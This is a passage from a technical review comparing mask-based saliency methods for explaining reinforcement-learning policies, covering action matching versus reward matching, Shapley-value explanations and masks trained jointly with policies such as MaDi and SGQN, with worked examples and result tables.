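All the randomness is in u, so m has an ordinary derivative with respect to q. Lowering the temperature τ moves m closer to 0 or 1 but makes the gradients noisier. With q = 0.7 and u = 0.4, m is 0.71 at τ = 0.5 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1.

*ATK* (Zhang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) uses this relaxation to choose which points in a camera image a robot should track, with an L1 penalty on the mask. For a binary mask, the L1 norm is the number of points kept, so the penalty adds α for each one. Horsch and colleagues use the "hard" version, which applies an exact 0 or 1 when computing the action and the smooth function's derivative when computing the gradient. The policy therefore never receives a partially dimmed input during training, but the gradient is approximate because it comes from a slightly different function.

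The hard concrete distribution, from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization* (2017), produces exact zeros and ones by stretching the relaxed sample from the range 0 to 1 to the range −0.1 to 1.1, and then clipping it to between 0 and 1. A sample of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and is clipped to 0, while 0.95 becomes 1.04 and is clipped to 1. At q = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, about half of all samples end up at exactly 0 or 1. This resembles the rescaling ReLU of Yang and colleagues, but here the clipping applies to a random sample, so a pixel that gets no gradient on one draw can get one on the next. The penalty can also apply to the probability that a value is above zero, in which case dimming a pixel from 1 to 0.4 does not reduce the penalty.

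For reward-trained masks, the main drawback of these methods is that they add randomness to a gradient that is already noisy. Each draw also gives the frozen policy an image with a different set of missing pixels, unlike the images it was trained on. To display a single mask at the end, the researcher still has to convert the probabilities, for example by keeping every pixel with q above 0.5.

### Smooth masks

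These constraints all allow a mask of scattered, isolated pixels, which is hard to interpret and may work only because of quirks in the network. A common remedy is to penalise total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring mask values. For a binary mask, this is the length of the boundary around the kept regions. A lane marking 2 pixels wide and 50 long has a boundary of 104, while a 10-by-10 square with the same area has a boundary of 40. The penalty therefore favours compact blobs over thin lines, which is a drawback when the policy uses lane markings to steer.

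On Mario, adding total variation to VisionMask's loss slightly lowered the insertion score, from 67.6 to 64.6, and Zuo and colleagues left it out. Fong and colleagues build smoothness into the mask instead of penalising roughness. They optimise a small, coarse mask and spread each of its values over the surrounding pixels with a smooth bump. Where bumps overlap, the mask takes approximately the largest value, because averaging would pull the peaks below 1. This removes the need to weight a smoothness term in the loss, but the bump's width limits how fine the mask can be, so a mask around a ball a few pixels wide would also keep some of the background.

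### What replaces the hidden pixels

Multiplying a pixel by 0 makes it black, which hides nothing if the pixel was already black, so Shi and colleagues added a small value to every pixel in Tennis before masking. If that value is 0.1, on a scale where white is 1, a black pixel becomes 0.1 when kept and 0 when hidden, and the policy can react to the difference. This only partly solves the problem, because the gradient is multiplied by 1.1 at a white pixel and by 0.1 at a black one. If the policy is equally sensitive to both, the penalty still hides the black pixel more easily.

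VisionMask and other methods blend in a replacement image r instead of black. The gradient for a mask value then contains the difference s − r instead of s, so the blind spot moves to the places where the image already looks like r.

Zuo and colleagues compared four fills on Mario. The mean fill is the average colour of the whole data set. The deletion test removes the top-ranked pixels first, and a lower score is better.

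| Fill | Accuracy (%) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 97.8 | 67.5 | 20.4 |
| Black | 95.9 | 51.7 | 16.8 |
| Mean colour | 97.6 | 54.5 | 18.2 |
| Blur | 94.4 | 56.9 | 25.0 |

The background fill has the best accuracy and insertion score, but the black fill has the best deletion score. The insertion and deletion procedures also use a fill, so if each mask was tested with its own fill, the scores are not strictly comparable. Black patches might lower the probability of the chosen action simply because the policy has never encountered them, which would improve the deletion score without the mask being any better.

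The background fill also requires a simple background. Zuo and colleagues chose the fill separately for each game, for example plain blue for Ms. Pac-Man and an image of the empty sea for Seaquest. Images from a car's camera have no equivalent background, because what lies behind an object changes with every frame.

Blurring needs no such choice and keeps the general colours of the scene. Fong and colleagues vary its strength with the mask, so a mask value of 0.4 gives 60% of the maximum blur. But a blurred lane marking can remain visible as a pale streak. If the policy can still steer by it, the mask can leave out the marking, and the heat map understates the marking's importance.

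Inpainting uses a separate generative network to fill the hidden region with something plausible, such as plain road where a truck had been. The result can look more like the policy's training images than a black or blurred patch does. However, the generative network has to run on every training image, and the mask then depends on its output as well as on the policy. If the mask hides a short stretch of the white line, the generative network may redraw it from the visible parts on either side. The car would then steer normally, so the mask would leave out a stretch of line that the policy was using.

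## Reward matching and action matching compared

The choice of target can change which parts of the image a mask keeps, even when the sparsity penalty and the fill stay the same. In Duckietown, Yang and colleagues' action-matched masks kept the white line on each edge of the road and the yellow line in the middle. Their reward-matched masks kept only the right white line, except on frames where the left white line was the only one in sight. Yang and colleagues conclude that the policy rarely needs the other two lines, and that action matching highlights them wrongly. The evidence for the first conclusion is fairly good, but whether the second is right depends on what a mask is supposed to explain.

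### The argument for reward matching

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect reward, without giving it correct actions to copy. Yang and colleagues infer from this that rewards represent an agent's behaviour directly and actions only indirectly. They accept output matching for image classifiers because classifiers are trained to produce particular outputs, the true labels.

Reward shaped the weights during training, but while the car drives, the frozen policy computes its steering from only the image and those weights. Training also doesn't guarantee that every feature the policy uses helps it earn reward, as the policy that brakes at red billboards shows. The comparison with classifiers also gives little support for matching reward, because a classifier's mask preserves the classifier's own output, whether or not it agrees with the label. If the classifier mistakes a dog for a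 wolf, the mask shows what led to "wolf". The counterpart of reward is the classifier's loss, which measures how good the output was. A mask that preserved the loss would show what the classifier needs to perform equally well, rather than what led to its output.

Yang and colleagues then point out that different actions can earn the same reward. Besides the example of steering left by 0.12 or 0.15, Yang and colleagues show six Duckietown frames with the action for the full image and the action for the masked image. Both actions earn the same reward to four decimal places. Three of the pairs are:

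| One action (velocity, steering) | Other action (velocity, steering) | Reward for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92, 0.85 | 0.86, 0.67 | 3.3812 |
| 0.30, 0.59 | 0.33, −0.40 | 3.7743 |
| 0.91, −0.16 | 0.70, −0.64 | 3.3931 |

These differences are much larger than 0.03. In the second pair, one action steers left and the other steers right. The two actions earn the same reward for one step, but holding one angle for a second would put the car in a different place than holding the other, so it is hard to accept them as the same behaviour.

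The pairs also give reason to doubt that the one-step reward distinguishes between actions. It includes a term for speed, yet velocities of 0.91 and 0.70 earn exactly the same reward. Perhaps a command takes longer than one step to affect the speed and position that the simulator measures. If so, almost any action would earn the same reward on the first step, and the reward would have as little effect on the mask as it does in games with sparse rewards. Reporting how much the reward varies across random actions from the same state would show whether this is the case.

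The other example in the argument uses two games, one in which the agent should catch balls and one in which it should avoid them. Given the same image, both agents move right, which earns +1 in the catching game and −1 in the avoiding game. Yang and colleagues suggest that one agent is moving towards the middle ball and the other is moving away from the left ball. They expect action matching to give both agents the same mask, because the action is the same.

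Two policies that choose the same action can have different action-matched masks, because a mask also depends on how the policy responds when parts of the image disappear. Suppose a catching agent and an avoiding agent both move right. If hiding the left ball stops the avoiding agent from moving right, its mask will keep that ball. If hiding the ball makes no difference to the catching agent, its mask will leave it out. The masks would be the same only if both policies responded to masked images in the same way, and reward matching could then also produce the same mask for both. For example, moving right might be the only action that earns +1 in the catching game and the only one that earns −1 in the avoiding game. In both games, a mask then matches the reward only if the policy still moves right, so the best mask is the same.

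Yang and colleagues conclude that action matching explains the neural network's computation and not the agent. For a frozen policy, though, the network alone determines the actions. Reward matching also depends on the environment, so its mask shows which parts of the input the network needs to earn its usual reward in that environment. Changing the reward function can therefore change the mask even when the policy stays the same.

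The most serious objection to reward matching is that a feature can be useless for earning reward and still change what the policy does. Suppose a billboard makes the car drift slightly to the left in a wide lane without reducing the reward. A reward-matched mask would leave out the billboard, so it wouldn't help someone find out why the car drifts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists the method of Yang and colleagues among those that explain why an agent chose an action, the question reward matching is least suited to answer.

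### Explaining behaviour and explaining performance

Work on Shapley values, which divide credit among the members of a team, treats explaining an agent's actions and explaining its performance as separate questions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives the example of an agent looking for the shortest route through a city. At one junction, left and right are equally good, and the agent turns left if it observes a road sign and right otherwise. The sign explains why the agent turned left but contributes nothing to its performance.

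To compute a Shapley value, imagine revealing the features of a state to the agent one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change it causes when it appears, averaged over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over orders of [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

C is the set of features revealed before feature i, and v(C) is the quantity being explained when the agent observes only the features in C. The credits add up to the difference between v with all features revealed and v with none.

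The choice of v determines what the credits measure. For behaviour, v(C) is the probability of the chosen action, averaged over the states the policy visits that share the known feature values. For performance, v(C) is the expected return when the agent acts on only the known features in the current state and on all features in every other state. K-step reward matching has nearly the same design as the performance version when K covers the whole episode, because its policy also gets the full observation back after the masked action.

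Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) give a similar numerical example in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. A car passes two junctions, each with a sign showing the direction and distance to the car's destination. Each turn gives a reward of −1, and arriving gives a reward of 10. At the first junction, both roads lead to the destination in the same number of turns. At the second, a wrong turn ends the episode. The policy follows the direction on the sign, or guesses if it can't observe the direction.

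| Junction and quantity | Direction hidden | Direction visible | Credit for direction | Credit for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, probability of the chosen turn | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First, return | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Second, return | 4 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

The direction fully determines the turn at the first junction but has no effect on the return there. At the second junction, guessing gives a return of 9 half the time and −1 the other half, so knowing the direction raises the expected return by 5.

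They also consider a policy that can choose the correct turn from the distance alone, because the first sign always reads 10 miles and the second always reads 2. Either feature is then enough, and the two share the credit equally. A sparse mask would normally keep only one of them, since adding the other would increase the penalty without improving the match. So when a mask leaves out a feature, the policy may be ignoring that feature, or it may be using it but have a substitute. Yang and colleagues call the yellow line redundant without distinguishing these possibilities. Their explanation suggests that the line has a substitute, because the lane has a fixed width and the position of the right line determines where the other lines are.

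Even when two features matter for both behaviour and performance, their relative importance can also differ between the two. In one state of a small grid world from the 2023 paper, knowing the horizontal position raises the probability of the best action more than knowing the vertical position does. Yet both features contribute equally to performance, because knowing the horizontal position also makes the worst action more likely.

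A feature's contribution to performance can be negative. In a taxi game, Beechey and colleagues found that knowing the passenger's destination before picking the passenger up lowered the expected return. An agent that knows the destination but not where the passenger is waiting tends to drive to the destination first. A saliency mask can't show that a contribution is negative, because its values run from 0 to 1. A reward-matched mask may keep a feature because hiding it would either lower or raise the policy's return, and the heat map looks the same in both cases.

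The 2025 paper adds predictions as a third thing to explain, and warns against confusing them with performance. Suppose an agent plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so the predicted return is always 0 and no square gets any credit for the prediction. But when the opponent has two in a row, the agent will lose unless it blocks, so the squares holding those two marks get the most credit for performance. Reward matching therefore can't replace the simulator with a comparison of the critic's value estimates for the full and masked images. In this game the estimates would match for every mask, including one that hid the opponent's winning threat.

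Explaining performance also takes more computation and data than explaining behaviour. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) can estimate contributions to behaviour by training a network on states that the policy has visited, with some features hidden. Contributions to performance require the expected return of a modified policy for every combination of a state and a set of known features. Their Minesweeper example has 16 features and about 175,000 states, so there are about 11 billion combinations. They train a single value network to cover all of them, but recorded data may contain few examples of what the modified policies would do, and collecting new data means running the environment again. Reward matching is more demanding than action matching for much the same reason.

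### A worked example

Suppose a policy's steering depends on two lines, the right white line and the yellow line. It steers 0.20 when both are visible, 0.17 with only the right line, 0.05 with only the yellow line and 0 with neither. Steering within 0.05 of 0.20 earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. The action error is half the squared difference in steering, the reward error is the squared difference in reward, and each line kept adds a fixed penalty. With a penalty of 0.0002 per line, the losses are:

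| Lines kept | Steering | Action error | Reward error | Total, action matching | Total, reward matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | **0.0004** | 0.0004 |
| Right only | 0.17 | 0.00045 | 0 | 0.00065 | **0.0002** |
| Yellow only | 0.05 | 0.01125 | 1 | 0.01145 | 1.0002 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |

Action matching keeps both lines because the yellow line changes the steering by 0.03. Reward matching keeps only the right line, since the car earns the same reward without the yellow one. If we use the masked outputs as v, the Shapley values for the right and yellow lines are 0.16 and 0.04 for steering, and 1 and 0 for reward.

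At a penalty of 0.001 per line, the total for action matching is 0.002 with both lines and 0.00145 with only the right one, so action matching now drops the yellow line, as reward matching still does. The two methods give the same mask for any penalty between 0.00045 and 0.01955. A difference between two masks at a single value of α is therefore weak evidence about their targets, since a stronger penalty might have removed it.

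Changing the reward can also reverse the result. If the car has to steer within 0.02 of 0.20 to earn any reward, steering 0.17 earns 0, and reward matching keeps both lines at either penalty. The policy's response to the yellow line is the same as before, since only the reward has changed.

In some cases, no value of α makes the two targets agree. Suppose that on an open road, a billboard shifts the steering by 0.10 without reducing the reward. Next to a parked truck, the truck's rear edge shifts the steering by 0.03, just enough to avoid a collision. Hiding the billboard adds 0.005 to the action error, but hiding the truck's edge adds only 0.00045. If the two cover the same number of pixels, any penalty strong enough to remove the billboard from an action-matched mask also removes the truck's edge. A reward-matched mask can drop the billboard and keep the truck's edge if its reward window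 is long enough to include the collision. This is the best argument for reward matching, and it holds even if action matching does explain the agent.

### Removing lines from the road

To test whether the policy needs each line, Yang and colleagues deleted it from the simulated road and measured the frozen policy's return over 100 random seeds. The return stayed about the same without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left white line, and fell sharply without the right white line.

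This is good evidence that the right line matters most for driving well. The policy drove using complete camera images of an altered road, so the result doesn't depend on a mask network or on how the policy reacts to blacked-out pixels. The slight fall without the left line also fits the reward-matched masks, which switch to that line when the others are out of sight.

However, the test measures return, so it can only show that a line is unnecessary for return. A policy can steer differently without the yellow line and still stay in its lane, as in the worked example. To show that the policy doesn't use it at all, one would have to compare the policy's steering on the same frames with and without the line.

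Removing one line at a time, like blurring one patch at a time, can miss features that substitute for each other. Most of the reward-matched masks hide both the yellow line and the left white line, so the most direct test of them would be a road with only the right white line, which Yang and colleagues did not include.

An earlier result suggests some caution about the yellow line. Shi and colleagues trained masks with different sparsity penalties for a single Duckietown policy and compared them with a hand-drawn mask of the right white line and the yellow line. They measured how much of the two lines each mask kept and how much of the background it removed. The product of these measures explained 50% to 76% of the variation in masked return, depending on the map, so masks that kept the two lines and little else tended to give higher returns. But the measure combines the two lines, so the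 white line may account for most of the relationship.

### A policy trained without the yellow line

Yang and colleagues then trained a new policy on a road with no yellow line and used action matching to explain its decisions on images that had one. The masks still highlighted the line. The researchers argue that the masks must be wrong, because the policy's decisions do not depend on a feature that was absent from its training.

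But a network can respond to something it was never trained on. Training on roads without a yellow line doesn't teach the policy to ignore one. If its early layers find white lines by detecting bright edges on dark asphalt, a yellow line may activate them too. The policy could then steer differently when the line appears, in which case an accurate action-matched mask would have to include the line.

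Yang and colleagues reason this way elsewhere in the same paper. When their reward-matched mask highlighted grass at a zigzag turn, which the training road did not have, they took it as a sign that the policy was mistakenly attending to the grass. So they treat an unfamiliar feature in a reward-matched mask as evidence about the policy, but one in an action-matched mask as an error in the method. Either explanation could be correct in either case. At the zigzag turn, for example, the mask network could also have made a mistake because the image was unfamiliar.

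A simple check would be to run the new policy on pairs of images that differ only in the yellow line. If it steered the same way for both, the masks would be wrong. Yang and colleagues don't report this check or a reward-matched mask for the new policy. Without these results, the experiment doesn't show that action matching highlights features the policy doesn't use.

### Separating the target from the optimiser

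The two kinds of mask differ in their training method as well as their target, since one uses supervised learning and the other uses reinforcement learning. To find out which difference matters, Yang and colleagues trained a third kind of mask by reinforcement learning, with the reward

r̃ = −D(a, ã)

where a is the frozen policy's action on the full image, ã is its action on the masked image and D is the distance between them. This is action matching with the optimiser of RL-in-RL. The resulting masks kept the yellow line, as the supervised ones had.

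This is the best designed of their experiments. It changes only the quantity being matched. The yellow line disappears from the mask when that quantity is reward, so noise in reinforcement learning probably doesn't explain why reward-matched masks omit it.

The remaining difference is the scale of the errors that α is weighed against. The six pairs of actions suggest that one step's reward may hardly change when a line is hidden. If hiding a line always causes a smaller error in reward than in action, the same α acts as a stronger penalty in reward matching. Reward matching would then produce a sparser mask even if the lines ranked in the same order for both targets.

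Yang and colleagues partly address this by training both kinds of mask with several values of α. The difference between the masks persisted, and they conclude that α does not cause it. Shi and colleagues had seen something similar with action-matched masks. When they raised α, the inner sides of the yellow line and the right white line stayed visible longest. The yellow line evidently has a substantial effect on the policy's actions, and a moderate increase in α doesn't remove it.

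The worked example shows why testing a limited range of α can't establish whether the matching target causes the difference between the masks. Action matching keeps the yellow line up to some penalty and drops it above that, so a comparison that stops below this threshold will always find a difference. Comparing masks that keep the same share of the image would be more informative. If an action-matched mask and a reward-matched mask each kept 2% of the pixels but kept different lines, the difference would have to come from the target.

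### Why action matching keeps the yellow line

Yang and colleagues suggest that the yellow line helps the policy determine the car's exact position and so reproduce the exact action. They tested this on three roads: the original, one without the yellow line and one with two extra yellow lines. On each road they recorded up to 500 steps of driving on full images and on masked images, and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of actions. The divergence was higher than on the original road without the yellow line, and lower with the extra lines.

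They interpret this as a kind of overfitting, in which the mask keeps a feature that improves the match but is irrelevant to reward. The measurements fit that description but also suggest that the policy uses the yellow line. If the policy's output didn't depend on the line, keeping it in the masked image could not directly bring the actions closer to the originals. The line could still have an indirect effect, because the mask network receives the full image and may mask other regions differently when the line is there.

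"Overfitting" is also a misleading word here. An overfitted model captures accidental patterns in its training data and does worse on new data. A mask that keeps the yellow line because the policy steers by it would still be accurate on new images, but it would include detail that someone interested only in reward doesn't need.

The lane experiments support a narrower conclusion than the one Yang and colleagues draw. The yellow line contributes little to this policy's return while the white lines are visible, so reward matching leaves it out. The line probably still influences the steering, so action matching includes it.

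### Returns on three Atari games

Yang and colleagues also compared average returns on masked images in three Atari games, over five random seeds:

| Game | Reward matching | Action matching (SSINet) | Patch blurring | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,802 | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,561 | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

The return with reward matching is 1.7% higher than with action matching on Enduro and 8.7% higher on Seaquest, but 0.3% lower on Space Invaders. Yang and colleagues call the two methods comparable, which is fair. They do not report how much returns varied between seeds, so even the gap on Seaquest may be due to chance. Without the return on full images, readers also cannot tell how closely either mask preserved the original performance.

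Before rounding, all nine figures in the last three columns match, to two decimal places, those that Shi and colleagues published in 2020. In that study, each figure is the average return, over five training runs, of a policy that learned the game from only the pixels that the mask kept. Yang and colleagues describe their measure as the return of the policy when it receives only masked images, which sounds like the frozen policy playing without further training. The first column is comparable with the rest if they trained new policies for it, but it measures something different if they ran the frozen policy.

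Training a new policy on masked images can show whether they contain enough information to play the game well, and it avoids the problem that the frozen policy has never trained on blacked-out images. But it can't show whether the mask keeps what the original policy used. Suppose the original policy steers by the yellow line, and a faulty mask keeps only the right white line. A new policy can learn to steer by the white line and earn just as much reward, so the faulty mask gets a perfect score. Beechey and colleagues raise this problem in their 2025 paper, where they consider retraining to find out how an agent would act with some features missing. The retrained policy solves a different optimisation problem, so it may not correspond to the original, particularly if the original was not optimal.

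A new policy could also learn from the shape of the mask. The mask network processes the full image, so the mask's shape can depend on objects that it hides. If the visible patch of road were always wider when a car was approaching, the new policy could learn to brake for a wide patch without receiving the car's pixels. Its return would then overstate how much information the visible pixels contain.

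The low scores for patch blurring and gradient maps are not very surprising, because only SSINet and RL-in-RL train their masks to leave a usable image. The table shows that both methods succeed at this, but it gives little evidence about which one explains a policy more accurately.

### Choosing between them

The choice between action matching and reward matching depends on what the user wants to know. An engineer investigating why a car swerved needs to know what changed its steering, including features with no effect on reward, so action matching is the natural choice. Beechey and colleagues (2023) describe someone who wants to know which parts of a car's observations matter most for driving well, to decide which parts of the road system to spend money improving. A reward-matched mask is closer to what that person needs.

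Yang and colleagues hope that the two methods will complement each other. They compare the features found by reward matching to a "safety boundary", the elements that guarantee the agent's expected performance. A mask trained on one step of reward can't guarantee this, because that reward doesn't reflect a collision two seconds later. Training both masks for the same policy could still be useful. A feature that appears only in the action-matched mask, like the yellow line, probably influences the policy without a measured loss of reward, and an engineer could remove it from the simulator to check.

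| | Action matching | Reward matching |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Recorded frames are enough (50,000 for SSINet) | Needs new samples from the simulator throughout training |
| Simulator | Unnecessary once the recordings exist | Must allow two actions from the same state, with up to 2K steps per sample for a K-step window |
| Gradient noise | Low, because the error in the action is known exactly | High, because the gradient relies on sampled actions and their rewards |
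| Sparse rewards | No effect on training | Most samples carry no information, and longer windows add cost and noise |
| Predicting actions | Well suited, since the mask keeps what changes the action most | Poorly suited, since the mask can omit features that change the action but not the reward |
| Finding what performance needs | Indirect: can keep features that don't affect reward and drop small corrections that prevent a crash | Direct, but only for rewards within the window and for one masked action at a time |

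## Masks learned together with the policy

Action matching and reward matching both explain an existing policy. If a researcher instead trains the mask and the policy together, the policy adapts to masked input, and the mask describes the resulting policy. The mask may be accurate for that policy, but it gives no information about an earlier one, which may have relied on different features.

Most researchers who train masks this way want a policy that still works when the background, lighting or colours change, and they treat the heat map as a by-product.

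### A mask trained by the critic

Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2024), in *MaDi*, put a small mask network, the Masker, in front of an agent that learns by soft actor-critic (SAC). In SAC, a critic learns to predict Q(s, a), and an actor learns to choose actions to which the critic gives high values. Both receive only the masked observation. For one recorded step, the critic's loss is

L = (Q(s̃, a) − y)², where y = r + γ·Q′(s̃′, a′)

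Here s̃′ is the next masked observation, a′ is the action the actor chooses there, and Q′ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. In SAC, y also includes a bonus for random behaviour. This loss updates both the critic and the Masker. The mask has no loss of its own and no sparsity penalty.

The reward r enters only through y, which counts as a fixed number during the update. The gradient at pixel p is therefore

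∂L/∂mₚ = 2(Q(s̃, a) − y) · Σ_c (∂Q/∂s̃ₚ,c) · sₚ,c

Backpropagation computes this gradient exactly, so MaDi avoids the noisy score-function gradient that reward matching for a frozen policy needs. But the mask then depends on how good the critic is, and early in training y consists largely of the critic's own estimates.

The Masker has three convolutional layers and about 10,000 weights, which add 0.2% to the size of the agent. Each layer combines a 3-by-3 neighbourhood, so the mask value at a pixel depends only on the 7-by-7 patch around it in a single frame. The Masker can therefore respond to a colour or a texture, but hardly at all to where an object is in the scene, and not to how it moves.

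### Why the mask hides anything

Essential pixels stay visible because hiding them makes the critic's predictions worse. When the agent's task is to balance a pole, for example, a mask that hid the pole would give the critic the same input whether the pole was upright or falling. The critic could not predict the return accurately in both cases, so its loss would rise, and gradient updates to the mask would make the pole visible again.

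It is harder to explain why the mask removes irrelevant pixels, since the loss has no penalty for keeping them. Grooten and colleagues rely on data augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images. By default, they average each image with a random photograph of a place. A background pixel then has a different value each time the program replays the same step, but the return it should predict stays the same.

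Suppose the critic's output includes a term w·m·x, where x is the value of a background pixel, m is its mask value and w is the weight the critic gives it. If augmentation makes x vary with variance v, this term adds w²m²v to the expected loss. With w = 2, m = 0.5 and v = 0.04, it adds 0.04, and halving m reduces this to 0.01. If there is no augmentation and the background never changes, w·m·x is a constant that the critic can cancel by adjusting another weight, so lowering m does not reduce the loss.

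An experiment by Grooten and colleagues supports this account. They trained agents on plain backgrounds and tested them on video backgrounds. Adding the Masker raised the average return over six tasks from 481 to 664 with augmentation, but only from 175 to 183 without it.

However, halving w in the example reduces the loss exactly as much as halving m. The critic can learn to ignore a pixel before the Masker has dimmed it, and after that the loss no longer trains the Masker to dim it. A bright pixel in a MaDi mask may therefore have no influence on the agent.

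The mask's overall brightness is also arbitrary, because halving every mask value and doubling the weights of the agent's first layer leaves every output unchanged. A frozen policy's weights can't change to compensate, so dimming its input at least tests how it responds.

### Benchmarks and a robot arm

The six tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies to balance, swing or walk, where an episode can earn at most 1,000. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps on the plain version. In the easy video test the ground remains visible, while in the hard one the video replaces it. The Distracting Control Suite also moves the camera and changes the colour of the body. SVEA is the agent on which MaDi builds, with the same augmentation but no mask, and SGQN is an earlier method that uses saliency maps during training. These are the average returns over five seeds:

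| Test | SAC | SVEA | SGQN | MaDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain background | 642 | 875 | 789 | 865 |
| Video, easy | 563 | 845 | 778 | 863 |
| Video, hard | 175 | 481 | 626 | 664 |
| Distracting Control Suite | 195 | 363 | 473 | 459 |

MaDi's mask helps most in the hard video test and does little harm on plain backgrounds. Even in the hard test, MaDi was significantly better than the best other method on only three of the six tasks, and significantly worse on two.

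MaDi's results depend heavily on the choice of augmentation. When Grooten and colleagues passed the images through a random convolution instead of blending in photographs, MaDi's average in the hard video test fell from 664 to 156. With a third augmentation, which uses colour thresholds to pick out the body, the average was 751. The masks were often clearer but occasionally completely black, for reasons they could not explain. A MaDi mask therefore partly reflects what the researcher chose to vary during training.

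The experiments with MaDi also included a real robot arm, which had to move a camera at its tip towards a red circle on a monitor. Training used a white background and lasted 100,000 steps, about two and a half hours. In the test, five videos played behind the circle. Near the end of an episode, MaDi's reward per step with the videos was 0.74, against 0.47 for SVEA and 0.32 for SAC. With the white background it was 1.95, so the videos still lowered MaDi's reward considerably.

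The task suits the Masker unusually well. The program computes the reward by finding red pixels in the camera image and giving more weight to those near the centre, so a network that detects red in a small patch can find nearly everything relevant to the task. Grooten and colleagues chose videos without strong reds and left open whether MaDi could pick out the circle among other red objects.

### Using the critic's gradients as the mask

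SGQN, the method of Bertoin and colleagues, has no network that filters the input. It thresholds the critic's gradients to get a binary mask M, which keeps the top 2% or 5% of pixels, and adds a consistency term to the critic's loss:

L_C = (Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²

The term resembles action matching, but it compares values instead of actions and changes the critic instead of the mask. If removing the low-gradient pixels changes the critic's estimate, training makes the critic depend less on them. A decoder also learns to predict the mask from an augmented copy of the image, which trains the agent's features to encode where the important pixels are.

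The consistency term and the prediction task each help, and they help much more together. Averaged over five tasks in the hard video test, SAC alone scored 126, SAC with the consistency term scored 362, SAC with the prediction task scored 375, and SAC with both scored 747.

Whether SGQN or MaDi generalises better depends on whose results one uses. In the MaDi comparison, SGQN scores lower than MaDi in the hard video test. But Bertoin and colleagues also tested SGQN with each action repeated for four steps, the setting used for MaDi. On the five tasks the papers appear to share, their SGQN averages 688, while MaDi averages 632. MaDi is lighter, since SGQN adds about 25% to the agent's size. SGQN also requires the researcher to set the share of pixels to keep.

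Bertoin and colleagues call SGQN interpretable by design because it predicts its own saliency map as it acts. That map comes from the critic, though, and the actor has its own layers. It also always receives the full image, so a pixel outside the map can still affect the action.

Their appendix suggests a further difficulty in interpreting the map, because two training runs could produce agents that depend on different features, each with a correct map of its own. An untrained critic has nearly random gradients, so the first masks keep pixels scattered over the whole image. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so such a sample is usually enough to predict the return. Many critics that rely on different pixels can therefore fit the training data equally well. The researchers take this as reassurance that a poor first mask won't ruin training.

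### When the mask itself fails to generalise

A mask can protect a policy from a new background only if the mask network handles that background correctly. Horsch and colleagues argue that researchers have overlooked this. The policy has the form π(M(s) ⊙ s), where M is the mask network, and M's behaviour on new images is as uncertain as the policy's own.

*DeGuV* (Pham, Chi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated robot arm that lifts a cube. MaDi's mask kept 76% of the image in an easy test scene and 54% in a hard one, although the task was the same. DeGuV's mask kept 16% in both. Its mask network computes the mask for the colour image from a depth image alone, which changes in colour and lighting do not affect. Like MaDi's network, it learns only from the critic's loss.

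Across four tasks, DeGuV's average return was 311, against 200 for MaDi and 168 for SGQN. The comparison isn't quite even, because DeGuV uses a depth camera and an extra loss that makes the agent's features similar for an image and its augmented copy. Pham and colleagues do not test the depth-based mask separately. Their mask can't respond to colour, so it would be identical for a red cube and a green cube of the same size in the same place, even if the policy had to treat them differently.

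Horsch and colleagues move the mask inside the policy. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, or tokens, each labelled with its position. Attention layers then let tokens exchange information. For every pair of tokens i and j, the network computes a probability

P(keep i–j) = sigmoid(qᵢ · kⱼ + b)

where qᵢ and kⱼ are short vectors computed from the two tokens and b is a constant. It draws a 0 or a 1 from this probability, using the Gumbel-softmax method to obtain a gradient. A 0 stops token i from receiving information from token j in that layer.

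The decision in the first layer depends on only two tokens, so a new object elsewhere in the image can't change it. Later layers work on tokens that have already exchanged information, but the earlier masks limit that exchange.

The method measures sparsity by counting the paths along which information can travel from the input to the action. For example, a model might have one token for the player, one for an enemy, and a single attention layer. Each token also passes straight through the layer, and the final step can read either token. With nothing masked, there are six paths. If the final step reads only the player's token, and that token receives information through attention from the enemy's token but not from itself, two paths remain. Cutting the link between the tokens leaves one path, and the enemy can no longer influence the action.

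Horsch and colleagues ran the tests on ten games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates levels automatically. They trained each policy with PPO on 200 levels for 25 million steps, then tested it on new levels. For comparison, they also trained two versions of the same attention network, one without a mask and one with a MaDi-style mask on the input. For six of the games, the table gives the average return over ten seeds, first on training levels and then on new levels.

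| Game | No mask | Input mask | Sparse masked attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 14.42 → 11.32 | 15.75 → 11.96 | 26.51 → 21.61 |
| Dodgeball | 5.33 → 3.85 | 6.81 → 4.86 | 13.24 → 10.95 |
| Chaser | 3.19 → 2.71 | 2.26 → 2.25 | 9.33 → 8.73 |
| Heist | 6.46 → 2.62 | 5.51 → 2.74 | 8.36 → 4.12 |
| Maze | 5.78 → 4.88 | 6.34 → 4.49 | 9.77 → 5.41 |
| Coinrun | 9.68 → 8.42 | 9.32 → 8.21 | 9.51 → 8.84 |

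On new levels, sparse masked attention was the best of these three in all ten games. A plain convolutional policy beat it only in Coinrun, where it scored 8.92. The input mask did better than no mask in four games and worse in six.

These improvements are large, but they are weak evidence that the input mask failed because it didn't generalise, since much of the gap is already there on the training levels. On new levels, the sparse policy kept more of its training return than the input-masked policy in Dodgeball (83% against 71%) but less in Maze (55% against 71%). Sparse attention seems to make these games easier to learn.

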